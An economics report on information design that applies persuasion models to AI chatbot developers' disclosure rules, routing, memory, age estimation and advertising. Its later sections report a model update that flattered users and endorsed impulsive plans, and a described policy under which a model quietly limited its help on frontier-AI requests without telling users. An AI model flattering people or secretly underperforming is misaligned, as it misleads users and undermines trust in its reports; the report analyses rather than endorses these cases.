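Peitz and Sobolev's firm wants to sell more of one product. A platform with several products can also profit by blurring the differences between them, as Rayo and Segal showed with their "baits" and "switches". Suppose two equally common advertisements earn π₁ and π₂ per click and have relevance v₁ and v₂. Under the same assumptions as before, giving both the same label changes the platform's average income per showing by −(π₁ − π₂)(v₁ − v₂)/4. This change is negative if the more profitable advertisement is also the more relevant one, so the platform labels them differently. If the more profitable advertisement is less relevant, as in the earlier example, the platform gains by giving both the same label. Bergemann and Bonatti's platform has no such reason to blur the differences between sellers, because a seller earns the most from the users who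 value its products the most.

An intermediary can also make money by revealing almost nothing. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studies a monopoly that tests products and sells certificates to sellers who already know their own quality. Suppose quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and buyers compete to pay what they expect a product to be worth. If the certifier publishes exact scores, it can earn at most 1/8 per seller, by charging 1/4 and certifying only the better half. If it instead gives the same certificate to everyone who pays, and buyers expect every seller to have one, a certified product sells for the average, 1/2. Buyers assume an uncertified product has quality 0 and pay nothing for it, so every seller is willing to pay up to 1/2 for a certificate. The certifier therefore takes the entire value of the market while telling buyers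 nothing. If some products have negative value to buyers, it reveals only whether a product's value is at least zero. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

### Hiding buyers' details from sellers

Hiding information can also help both sides. Romanyuk and Smolin (2018), in *Cream Skimming and Information Design in Matching Markets*, study platforms such as Uber, where a seller who accepts one buyer is unavailable to others for a while. Suppose 100 drivers get 80 ride requests an hour, each ride takes an hour, and half the rides earn the driver $10 and half earn $2. Drivers who can see the destination turn down the $2 rides, because waiting for a $10 ride earns them an average of $4 an hour. Passengers then get 40 rides an hour. If the platform hides the destination, drivers expect $6 from any ride and accept them all, so passengers get 80 rides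 an hour and drivers earn an average of $4.80. Drivers earn less when they can see the destination because those who reject the $2 rides all compete for the same $10 rides.

When drivers are all alike, a platform that sends two messages, in effect "accept" and "reject", can reach any efficient outcome that leaves drivers with some profit. When drivers differ in ways the platform can't see, the best policy often gives good and middling rides the same label and describes the worst rides in detail, so that only drivers who don't mind those rides accept them. Hiding information can also put off drivers who would have accepted only the easy rides, and if there are enough of these drivers, full disclosure is best.

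### Selling influence to interested parties

The person who pays an intermediary for influence may not be selling anything. *The Design and Price of Influence* (Boleslavsky and Kolb, 2025) studies a monopolist that runs studies for clients who want to sway a decision-maker. Suppose a lawmaker is choosing whether to subsidise solar or nuclear power, or to wait. Solar and nuclear start out equally likely to be the better choice. The lawmaker will back nuclear if the probability that it is better reaches two thirds, and solar if that probability falls to a quarter. One possible study would lead the lawmaker to back nuclear 75 percent of the time and solar 25 percent. Another would lead to solar 67 percent of the time and nuclear 33 percent. The monopolist doesn't know how strongly a client favours either technology.

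For one distribution of clients that Boleslavsky and Kolb use, the monopolist charges 0.75 for the study tilted towards nuclear, 0.58 for the one tilted towards solar, and 0.50 for a neutral study that leads to each outcome half the time. Half of the clients buy the neutral study. It is worth the same to all of them, so the monopolist can charge its full value and serve lukewarm clients without cutting the price of the tilted studies. In this case, the neutral study can reveal the truth, so the lawmaker may learn more than if clients designed their own studies, even though the monopolist cares only about its fees. The lawmaker can also benefit if the monopolist threatens to run an unwelcome study on clients who don't pay. If the monopolist can charge only for access and the clients design the studies, information can get worse.

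### An adviser who is only slightly biased

Kyriazis and Lou (2026), in *Information Intermediaries in Monopolistic Screening*, show that a less biased adviser is not always better for consumers once the seller responds. Their adviser, who might be a technology reviewer, cares about consumers but also likes them to buy high-quality products. The bias, b, is the extra weight the adviser puts on each unit of quality. The seller chooses its products and prices first, and the adviser then decides what to tell consumers about how much they would value the products.

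When values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and quality q costs q²/2, their formulas give the following average consumer surplus:

| Adviser's bias (b) | Products on sale | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2/15 | 2 | 0.0237 |
| 1/9 | 2* | 0.0219 |
| 1/10 | 3 | 0.0280 |
| 0 | a continuous range | 0.0417 |

\* The seller is about to add a third product, which at this point would have a quality of zero.

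Consumers do best with an unbiased adviser, but they lose when the bias falls from 2/15 to 1/9. In that range, the seller charges the full value for its basic product, so only people who buy the premium one gain anything. A less biased adviser sends fewer people to the premium product, 22 percent instead of 27, and this loss outweighs the better deal for those who still buy it. When the bias falls below 1/9, the seller adds a third product and consumer surplus rises again. The seller's profit falls throughout as the bias decreases. If the seller informed consumers itself, they would get no surplus, but Kyriazis and Lou find that total surplus would be higher than with a less biased adviser.

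### Efficient matches and fair shares

Whether a platform matches people well depends mainly on whether it earns more from a better match. Bergemann and Bonatti's platform earns more because sellers can tailor their offers to each user and the platform collects most of what they gain. The developer in the sponsored plan example earns the same fee whether or not the plan suits the buyer. Peitz and Sobolev's platform shares in the profit, but that profit comes from charging every buyer the same price, and a bad match at that price still makes money. A good match also needs a seller who will accept the buyer, which is why the ride-hailing platform did better by telling drivers less.

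Each party's share of the gains depends on what it could get without the platform. If sellers would lose the platform's users by refusing to pay, they give up nearly everything they earn from them. Buyers keep only as much as they could get by shopping elsewhere, and sellers can make shopping elsewhere less attractive.

An efficient match can therefore be a poor deal for the buyer. When all 100 phone customers use the platform, each gets the ideal plan and total surplus is 325, the highest in the example, but the platform takes all of it. If the platform could tell the company only that these customers prefer its plans, total surplus would be 300 and customers would keep 50 of it. Whether the second arrangement is fairer, and whether that is worth losing 25 in total surplus, depends on how much more a gain to buyers should count than a gain to the platform, which the theory doesn't settle.

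## Whether the sender keeps its rule and whether users understand it

Almost all the calculations so far assume that the intermediary follows its disclosure rule, and that users know the rule and reason correctly from it. Neither assumption is obviously true when a company can rewrite its assistant's instructions overnight. The original phone plan example, in which all users have a threshold of 0.5 and the developer's best rule makes 60 sales per 100 users, shows how much the results depend on each assumption.

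### When the assistant can say anything

If the developer can choose its message freely in each conversation, its messages become cheap talk again, and sales fall from 60 to zero. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) explains why, for any sender that cares only about what the receiver does. Such a sender always picks the message that serves it best, so all the messages it uses must be equally good for it. Users' beliefs after hearing a message must average to the prior of 0.3, so at least one message leaves them at 0.3 or below, where nobody buys. Since that message produces no sales, the others can't produce any either.

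On the payoff graph, a committed sender can join any two points with a straight line, but a sender without commitment can use only flat lines. The highest payoff that flat lines can reach at each prior is the *quasiconcave closure*. The plan's graph is a single upward step, and no flat line at height 1 reaches a prior of 0.3, so the developer gets 0 without commitment. The concave closure has a height of 0.6 there, so commitment is worth 0.6 to the developer.

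Talk can be useful even when the sender can't commit to a rule. Lipnowski and Ravid's example of a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms also applies to an assistant recommending phone plans. Suppose exactly one of a basic and a premium plan suits the user, with equal probability, and the user buys a plan only if they are at least 75% sure it is the right one. The developer earns 1 for a basic sale and 2 for a premium sale. If users believed everything, the assistant would always say "premium". Suppose instead it says "premium" to everyone the premium plan suits and to a third of the others. A user who hears "premium" is then exactly 75% sure, and so is indifferent to buying. If half of these users buy, either recommendation earns the developer 1 on average, so it has no reason to depart from this pattern. The assistant makes "premium" believable by making it less informative. With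 commitment, the developer would earn 5/3 on average.

### When the rule holds only some of the time

A real developer is probably only partly committed to its announced rule. Suppose the rule governs each conversation with probability c, and otherwise the assistant recommends the phone plan whatever the facts. The user can't tell which has happened. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) solves the general version of this problem.

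The 30 users in 100 whom the plan suits get the recommendation either way. Let y be the probability that the announced rule recommends the plan to a user it doesn't suit. Such a user actually gets the recommendation with probability cy + (1 − c). Users will buy as long as the unsuited recipients don't outnumber the 30 suited ones:

70 × (cy + 1 − c) ≤ 30, or y ≤ 1 − 4/(7c).

The developer sets y at this limit, which keeps the number of unsuited buyers at 30 and total sales at 60. The limit reaches zero when c is 4/7, or about 0.57. If c is any lower, even a rule that never recommends the plan to an unsuited user can't make up for the conversations in which the rule doesn't hold.

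| Probability that the rule holds (c) | Unsuited users recommended under the announced rule (of 70) | Probability of a good fit if the rule were certain to hold | Actual probability of a good fit, given a recommendation | Sales per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 60 |
| 4/7 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.46 | 0 |

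The announced rule becomes more honest as c falls, and it is fully revealing when c reaches 4/7. Users gain nothing from this, because the extra honesty only offsets the conversations in which the assistant ignores the rule. A very honest published policy may therefore be a response to users' doubts about whether the company follows it.

Lipnowski and colleagues call the sudden loss of all 60 sales a collapse of trust. They prove that every problem of this kind has such a drop for some prior and some level of credibility, unless the sender could already get its favourite action in every state by revealing the truth. Drops right at full credibility are rare, so a developer that almost always keeps its rule loses little. This result assumes that when the theory allows several responses, users choose the one that suits the sender best. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), a companion paper,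 finds that the result near full credibility holds without that assumption for almost all receiver preferences.

More demanding users need the developer to be more credible. The cautious users from earlier, who need a probability of 0.75, won't buy unless c is at least 6/7. Below that, no recommendation can persuade them, so a developer using a common rule aims it at the trusting users instead. The trusting users then lose the gain of 0.1 each that they had when the rule was strict enough to persuade the cautious ones.

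In other problems, doubt helps the receiver. Lipnowski and colleagues describe a head of state who wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment (2) if the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, none if it is below 1/4, and a small one (1) in between. With full credibility, the leader commissions a vague report that leads the firm to put that probability at either 1/4 or 3/4. Investment averages 1.5, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the leader can dictate the bank's message a third of the time, the leader's best choice is to commission a fully revealing report. Investment then averages 4/3, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. If the leader can dictate the message any more often than that, the report becomes useless and the firm's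 expected profit falls back to 1/4.

The leader at first hides some of the bad news, but reveals more of it when there is doubt. The phone plan developer has no bad news left to hide, because "not for you" already tells users for certain that the plan doesn't suit them.

### When outsiders can count the recommendations

Users can't watch an assistant apply its rule, but someone might be able to count how often it recommends the plan. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies a sender that can depart from its rule only in ways that don't change how often it sends each message overall. Universities are in roughly this position if they publish how many A grades they award but not how they mark.

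In one of Lin and Liu's examples, a used-car dealer has the same numbers as the phone plan, so its best rule passes 60 percent of the cars. But the dealer would rather keep an unsold good car than an unsold bad one. It can therefore fail all the good cars and pass the same number of extra bad ones, and buyers still see a pass rate of 60 percent. Buyers who foresee this won't trust a pass, and Lin and Liu show that no informative rule is credible. In their second example, a school gains more from placing a strong graduate than a weak one. Passing weak graduates in place of strong ones would hurt the school, so its 60 percent rule is credible.

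The phone plan's developer earns the same fee from every buyer, so it gains nothing from a swap. Lin and Liu prove that every disclosure rule is credible when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. So a trustworthy count of how many users get the recommendation would be enough to support all 60 sales, even if nobody could inspect the assistant.

The terms of the fee now matter. Suppose the phone company also gave the developer a share of any extra charges, and unsuited users ran up more of them. The developer would then gain by recommending the plan to an unsuited user rather than a suited one, and sales would fall to zero. If the developer instead had to return part of its fee when an unsuited user cancelled, it would be like the school.

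### What people did in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2019), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested these predictions on 384 undergraduates at New York University. Each round began with a random draw from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. This is the phone plan example with a prior of one third, so a committed sender should say "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue.

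The sender first chose a rule, which the receiver saw, then learned the colour and could secretly revise the message. The original rule still determined the message the receiver got with probability 0.2, 0.8 or 1, depending on the treatment. With the experiment's numbers, persuasion should require this probability to be at least 0.5. Senders could say anything in half of the treatments, and in the other half they could withhold the colour but not misstate it.

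Participants played 25 rounds with changing partners. The table shows how much information senders conveyed in the last ten rounds, measured as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a receiver who reasoned correctly would make.

| Treatment | Rule holds 20% of the time | Rule holds 80% of the time | Rule always holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free messages, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
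| Free messages, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable messages, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable messages, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment made senders more informative when they could say anything and less informative when they could only withhold. In the treatment with free messages and a rule that held 80 percent of the time, the announced rules had a correlation of 0.43 and the secret revisions only 0.02, so senders promised informative messages and then used the revisions to make them almost uninformative. Receivers seem to have understood this. When the announced rule made a "red" message more likely than not to be true, they guessed red about 40 percentage points more often if the rule always held than if it held 20 percent of the time.

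The sizes fit the theory less well. Under full commitment, free and verifiable messages should convey the same amount of information, but verifiable messages conveyed more than twice as much. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", where senders act as if they had no commitment. A sender without commitment sends uninformative messages if it can say anything, but reveals everything if it can't lie. In the 80 percent treatments, about three in ten of the strategies with free messages, and a third of those with verifiable ones, looked like those of such a sender.

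A company that measures sales across millions of conversations is less likely to overlook its commitment power. The receivers' behaviour may carry over better to chatbot users. As a group, receivers became gradually more willing to guess red as the evidence improved, rather than switching sharply at 0.5. This made it worthwhile for senders with free messages and full commitment to be more honest than the theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.60. A developer facing users like these would leave some margin by recommending the plan to fewer than 30 unsuited users. But the laboratory receivers saw the sender's rule on a screen in every round and learned the ball's colour afterwards, while few chatbot users get either kind of help.

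### Users who misjudge the evidence

People often revise their beliefs too little or too much, and sometimes ignore how common something was to begin with. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) shows that the concave closure still gives the sender's best payoff if the user's belief after a message depends only on the correct posterior, which covers many such errors. The sender calculates what it would earn at each correct posterior, given the user's distorted version of it, and takes the concave closure of the resulting graph.

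Applied to the phone plan, the method gives very different results for different errors:

| How users revise their beliefs | Correct probability at which they buy | Sales per 100 users | User surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | never | 0 | 0 |
| Half as far as they should | 0.7 | 43 | 0.09 |
| Correctly | 0.5 | 60 | 0 |
| Ignoring the prior | 0.3 | 100 | −0.20 |

Users who move only halfway towards the correct posterior force the developer to give better advice. They make mistakes but end up better off than users who reason perfectly. De Clippel and Zhang find a similar result for a customer biased against a firm's product.

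Users who ignore the prior consider only how much more likely a recommendation is when the plan suits them than when it doesn't. If the assistant recommends the plan to everyone, a recommendation is equally likely in both cases, so these users put the chance of a good fit at 50 percent and buy. They would not have bought without the recommendation, even though it gave them no information, so the theory's guarantee that users can't lose on average no longer holds.

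Errors like these can also invalidate the earlier result that the developer needs only two messages, "buy" and "don't buy". With some distortions, a user might buy after hearing either of two detailed messages, but not after hearing only that one of the two applies. The order of messages may also matter when advice arrives over a long chat. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) finds that splitting the information into two steps gives the sender no new outcomes if the receiver's updating rule is "divisible", meaning that evidence has the same effect whether it arrives all at once or in pieces.

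### Choosing products by the mistakes people make about them

The users in the table misread the assistant's messages. Users can also misjudge a product, and an intermediary with many products can exploit this by choosing which one to show. *Steering Fallible Consumers* (Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi, 2023) compares three ways to choose: by the product's true value to the consumer, by how much the consumer will overrate it, and by how much the consumer will think it is worth. The consumers in the paper don't take into account that someone is choosing which product to show them.

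Suppose an assistant can show a user one of many phone plans. As before, 30 percent of the plans suit the user and are worth 0.5, and the rest are worth −0.5. The user overrates a quarter of the plans by 1, perhaps because the extra charges are hard to find. The user underrates another quarter by 1 and judges the rest correctly. These errors are unrelated to whether a plan suits the user. The user buys any plan that seems to be worth more than 0.

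| Which plan the assistant shows | Sales per 100 users | User surplus |
|---|---|---|
| One picked at random | 40 | 0.025 |
| One that suits the user | 75 | 0.375 |
| One that the user overrates | 100 | −0.20 |
| One that suits the user and that they overrate | 100 | 0.50 |

The last two methods both sell to everyone, but showing overrated plans without regard to fit leaves users worse off than a random choice would. A user who knew that the assistant showed only overrated plans would subtract 1 from how good each plan seemed, see its true value and buy only if it suited them, for an average gain of 0.15. Heidhues and colleagues prove that this kind of steering benefits rational consumers when there are many products and the intermediary knows the consumer's errors exactly. It harms naive consumers if the products they would have turned down are bad for them on average.

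The last row of the table depends on fixed prices. If the seller could charge whatever the user thought the plan was worth, the price would rise by 1.5 for a plan worth only 0.5, and each buyer would lose 1.

Heidhues and colleagues argue that a lot of online steering exploits consumers' mistakes. Their main evidence is the *A/B test*, in which a company shows different versions of a page or message to different users and keeps the version that sells more. The product is the same in both versions, so a better product can't explain the higher sales. The winning version may have explained the product more clearly, which would help users, or it may have misled them more, and sales figures alone don't show which. Heidhues and colleagues add that intermediaries gain less by exploiting mistakes when consumers are rational, so the popularity of these methods suggests that many consumers aren't.

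### What a chatbot user can observe

A model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine its answers, resemble commitment. Given the same question, instructions and settings, the model has the same probability of giving each answer, and nobody at the company decides in each conversation whether to recommend the plan. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model thousands of times to estimate its rule.

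The weights are only one part of the product most people use. The developer also writes a *system prompt*, instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that users normally don't see. The developer can rewrite the prompt, replace the model, send some questions to a different model or try out a new version on a fraction of users. Any of these could change the disclosure rule while the screen looks the same. For the user, c is the probability that none of them has changed the rule the user has in mind.

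OpenAI described one such change in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well in standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. On April 27 it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began to restore the previous version.

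OpenAI wasn't trying to sell anything with this update, and it described the flattery as unintended. But its tests had the weakness that Heidhues and colleagues describe, because a thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, not that it was right.

Many users complained about the new tone within days, though users couldn't see the training signal, the test results or the edit to the system prompt. The update made praise much more common, which in Lin and Liu's terms changed the overall frequency of messages. Suppose an update had instead made the model praise more bad business plans and fewer good ones, with the same amount of praise overall. A user with one business plan would have had almost no way to notice.

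OpenAI also publishes a rule of sorts, its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version in force in April 2025 already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. The model's behaviour therefore differed from the public rule for several days, and users could not have learned this by reading the rule.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. The change may well produce better answers, but it makes the rule harder to check, because people can disagree about whether an answer showed enough care, while anyone can see whether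 it broke a formatting instruction.

Users can read the Model Spec and compare versions, but they can't observe whether the model followed it in their own conversations. Outside audits could partly fill this gap. The document also doesn't specify how often a model will give each message in each state, which a user would need to know to calculate a posterior. Suppose a user takes the value of honesty to mean that an assistant will never recommend a phone plan that doesn't suit them, and fears that when this rule doesn't apply, the assistant recommends the plan to everyone. A user with a threshold of 0.5 should then buy only if they think there is at least a 4/7 chance that the rule governs their conversation. A cautious user would need a chance of at least 6/7.

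## Where an AI developer decides what different users get

As of late 2026, the developers of the large chatbots treat some users differently from others in at least seven ways, most of which they describe on their own help pages. Some of these affect which model answers a user, while others affect what a given model tells that user. OpenAI says the ads it introduced in ChatGPT in February 2026 do neither, because they appear below the answer and don't influence it.

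A weaker model makes more mistakes of every kind, but those mistakes don't favour a sponsor. To steer users towards a particular phone plan, a developer has to change what the model tells them.

| Lever | Acts on | What changes, and for whom | What users know of the rule | Way out | Developer's main interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid plans | Model | Free and cheap plans get a weaker model | The model for each plan is public | Pay more | Revenue, computing costs |
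| Automatic routing | Model | Users at a limit, or with a risky-looking request, get a weaker model | Usually a notice, but not the exact test | Wait, reword or switch by hand | Computing costs, preventing misuse |
| Verified access | Model | Approved security workers get models with fewer restrictions | The terms are public | Apply, or go without | Preventing misuse, limiting liability |
| Age estimation | Answer | Accounts that seem to belong to under-18s get less sensitive content | Examples of the signals, but not their weights | Prove age with a selfie or ID | Protecting minors, limiting liability |
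| Memory | Answer | Answers draw on a user's past chats | Users can't see how a memory changed an answer | Turn it off, or use a temporary chat | A more useful product, ad targeting |
| A business's instructions | Answer | Customers of that business get answers within its limits | Normally only the business knows | Use another service | Sales to businesses |
| Advertising | Separate message | Free and cheap plans show ads | Examples of the signals, but not their weights | Pay more, or accept lower limits | Revenue |

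### Paid plans and automatic routing

A weak model can leave users as badly off as a biased one. Suppose a free assistant honestly judges whether the phone plan suits each user, but is wrong about 20 percent of the users it suits and 20 percent of those it doesn't. It recommends the plan to 24 of the 30 users it suits and to 14 of the other 70. A recommendation is then right 63 percent of the time, so trusting users still buy, for an average surplus of 0.05. They would get 0.15 from an honest assistant that made no mistakes, and 0.05 from one that judged every case correctly but also recommended the plan to 20 unsuited users to earn more fees. Cautious users, who need to be 75 percent sure, would ignore the weak assistant.

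According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, got GPT-5.6 Luna in late November 2026. Luna was the fastest and lowest-cost model in its family. Plus subscribers could use GPT-6 models and choose how long the model thinks before it answers. Only the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans included GPT-6 Pro, which was for the hardest questions.

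This rule is public, but users may not know it. The Decoder, a technology news site, tested the plans and found the gap in quality "hard to miss", but observed that many people assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT". Even people who follow the news could be confused. News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) reported that free users would get GPT-6 Luna from October 8, yet the help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna seven weeks later.

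Luna is cheap to run, which is enough to explain why free users get it. OpenAI also gave them unlimited text chats and a button that makes Luna think for longer, so the free service improved in some ways. But a better free model would tempt subscribers to stop paying, which gives a developer another reason to hold it back. The phone company in an earlier example kept its basic plan worse than it needed to be for the same reason. Both motives lead to the same product, so outsiders can't easily tell them apart.

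ChatGPT's routing used to depend partly on how hard a question seemed. In June 2026, OpenAI let users turn on or off automatic switching between its fast model and its slower, more careful one. By October, the fast setting on the Plus and Pro plans no longer switched to more thinking for complex requests, even if the user asked it to "think harder", though OpenAI noted that ChatGPT could still switch for safety. A rule that lets users choose is easier to understand than a hidden router, but it assumes they can recognise a hard question. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may not realise that the question is hard.

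Other switches still happen automatically. A subscriber on the $200 Pro plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro moves to GPT-5.6 with medium thinking. Developers also use *classifiers*, programs that sort requests by risk, to send suspicious requests to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes this for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026 whose high-risk traffic went to the older GPT-5.2. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, switches flagged requests away from its Claude Fable models by default. Users who turn this off still don't get Fable's answer to a flagged request. The conversation pauses, and they can reword the request or send it to a less capable model themselves.

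One of Anthropic's limits was at first invisible to users. The software developer Simon Willison describes a policy "tucked away" in the technical document released with the model. Under it, Fable would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would switch these requests to another model, Opus 4.8, and let users see the switch. Willison welcomed this but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. This category is harder to defend than limits on cyberattacks, because Anthropic competes with the people whose requests it limits.

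Suppose a model gives an engineer right answers 95 percent of the time when it helps fully and 50 percent of the time when it limits its help, which it does on one request in ten. If the engineer can't tell when help is limited, each answer has a 90.5 percent chance of being right, and the engineer doesn't know which to check. If the engineer can tell, they can take those requests elsewhere and rely on the other answers, which are right 95 percent of the time. Knowing this makes the engineer much better off even though the model is no more accurate.

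One argument for secrecy is that people who see a notice can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. Anthropic now discourages this partly by charging for some requests that it blocks before the model has produced anything, including those flagged for biology and for frontier model development. It says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It chose the categories with the fewest false alarms, but it still charges innocent users whose requests it flags by mistake.

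### Age, memory and a business's instructions

Since August 2026, ChatGPT has had a separate version for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in it if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The estimate can override the date of birth on the account. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses signals such as the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The teenage version reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or romantic roleplay and content that promotes extreme dieting.

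When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it defaults to the safer version, so some adults will get that version by mistake. If a new estimate moves an adult's account to the safer version, they get an email and can prove their age to Persona, an outside company that may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI doesn't receive the picture or the document. Adults who aren't willing to give up some privacy to Persona keep getting restricted answers.

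OpenAI probably restricts accounts it believes belong to minors in order to protect children and to avoid lawsuits and regulation. These motives also give it a reason to err on the side of restriction when it is unsure of a user's age. Revenue doesn't explain the restrictions, because OpenAI shows no ads in these accounts and so loses money on each adult it misclassifies.

Memory is the feature closest to the theory's personalised rules. If a user leaves it on, ChatGPT may save facts about them and draw on earlier chats. An assistant that remembers how much a user travels can better judge whether the phone plan suits them. A developer could also use the same record to judge how much convincing the user needs. Nothing on OpenAI's help pages suggests that it uses memory this way, but a user couldn't detect such use from a single conversation.

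Users could roughly test whether memory affects ChatGPT's answers by asking the same question with memory on and again in a Temporary Chat, which neither uses nor updates memory. Answers vary anyway, so one comparison proves little, but a recommendation that repeatedly differed with memory off would be worth asking about.

Businesses that build services on a developer's model add their own instructions in the system prompt. A phone company can tell the model to discuss only the company's plans, or to mention the cheapest one only when a customer asks. The business therefore chooses the disclosure rule, within the developer's limits, and the customer may not even know whose model it is. Administrators of ChatGPT's Business and Enterprise plans can also control which models employees use. The developer lets the business decide so much because it wants to sell to the business. In the theory's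 terms, the developer and the business are both senders, and a customer who trusts the developer's published principles may be relying on the wrong sender.

### Advertising below the answer

OpenAI published five principles before it ran any ads. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) they are:

- mission alignment: advertising should help make AI more accessible;
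- answer independence: ads don't influence answers, and they are always separate and clearly labelled;
- conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps chats private from advertisers and never sells them users' data;
- choice and control: users can turn off personalisation and clear their ad data, and there will always be a way to avoid ads;
- long-term value: OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

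OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, and by the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October 21 the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

If OpenAI keeps to answer independence, the sponsored plan in this report's running example doesn't describe ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads run on separate systems and that by default ChatGPT can't see which ads a user is shown. A user who wants to discuss an ad has to share it with the model. This makes it hard for a particular ad to affect the answer above it. Researchers have tested different arrangements, in which the model's instructions mention a sponsor.

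With its ads, ChatGPT looks more like the platform in Bergemann and Bonatti's model, which shows each user one product. ChatGPT shows one ad unit below a response and picks it using the current conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and the advertiser's hints and targeting choices. If the user allows personalisation, it can also use past chats, memory and earlier reactions to ads. But the user also sees the response, and if it compares rival phone plans, it works rather like the free search results that make sellers compete in the model.

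The rule for ranking ads has changed since the launch. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that if several advertisers were eligible, the most relevant ad would come first. By October, the help page said that the order depended on a combination of factors, "including relevance and advertiser bids". The page doesn't give the weights. Of the two ads in Rayo and Segal's model, one has relevance 0.8 and pays $1 a click, and the other has relevance 0.2. Ranking by relevance always puts the first ad on top. If the system instead multiplied relevance by the bid, the less relevant ad would come first if it paid more than $4 a click. This wouldn't violate answer independence, which applies to answers and not to the choice of ad.

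Advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks, never a user's chats or profile, so the phone company in the earlier examples couldn't use ChatGPT to find out what each buyer would pay. It might still learn something about buyers from which ad they click. It could run one ad for people asking about the cheapest plan and another for people asking about the best plan for business travel, and link them to pages with different offers. OpenAI said at launch that it would build safeguards against narrow targeting. An advertiser can learn less if those safeguards keep the groups broad.

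Free users can avoid ads without paying, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers, who paid $8 a month in the United States at launch, don't have that option and must either upgrade or return to the Free plan. Users can separately turn off personalisation, but they still see ads that match the current chat. The default also seems to depend on where the user is. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes an August rollout in which OpenAI asked users before personalising ads, and personalised ads were not initially available in most of Europe.

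### Why sorting users can serve the public

In the locked-account example, a rule that applied to everyone left an account's owner uninformed because a thief would have seen the same message. This problem comes up constantly in cybersecurity. A security worker who has found a flaw in a program may need working attack code to test a repair, but a criminal could use the same code to break in.

Suppose 1 percent of the people who ask for such help are malicious. An honest asker gains 1 from an answer, while answering a malicious asker causes 200 in harm. Answering everyone is worth an average of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01 per asker, so if the same rule must apply to everyone, the best rule is to refuse them all, including the 99 percent who mean well.

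Suppose the developer can check who is asking, and the check passes 90 percent of honest askers and 5 percent of malicious ones. Answering only those who pass has an expected value of 0.99 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 200 = 0.891 − 0.1, or about +0.79.

| Policy | Benefit per asker | Harm per asker | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0.99 | 2.00 | −1.01 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
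| Answer those who pass the check | 0.89 | 0.10 | +0.79 |
| The same, if half of malicious askers pass | 0.89 | 1.00 | −0.11 |

The check doesn't have to be very good, since it is worth having until about 45 percent of malicious askers get through. The size of the harm matters more. If a malicious answer did more than about 1,780 worth of harm instead of 200, the developer should refuse everyone even with the original check. So it could be right to give thousands of people access to hacking tools and almost nobody access to help with dangerous viruses.

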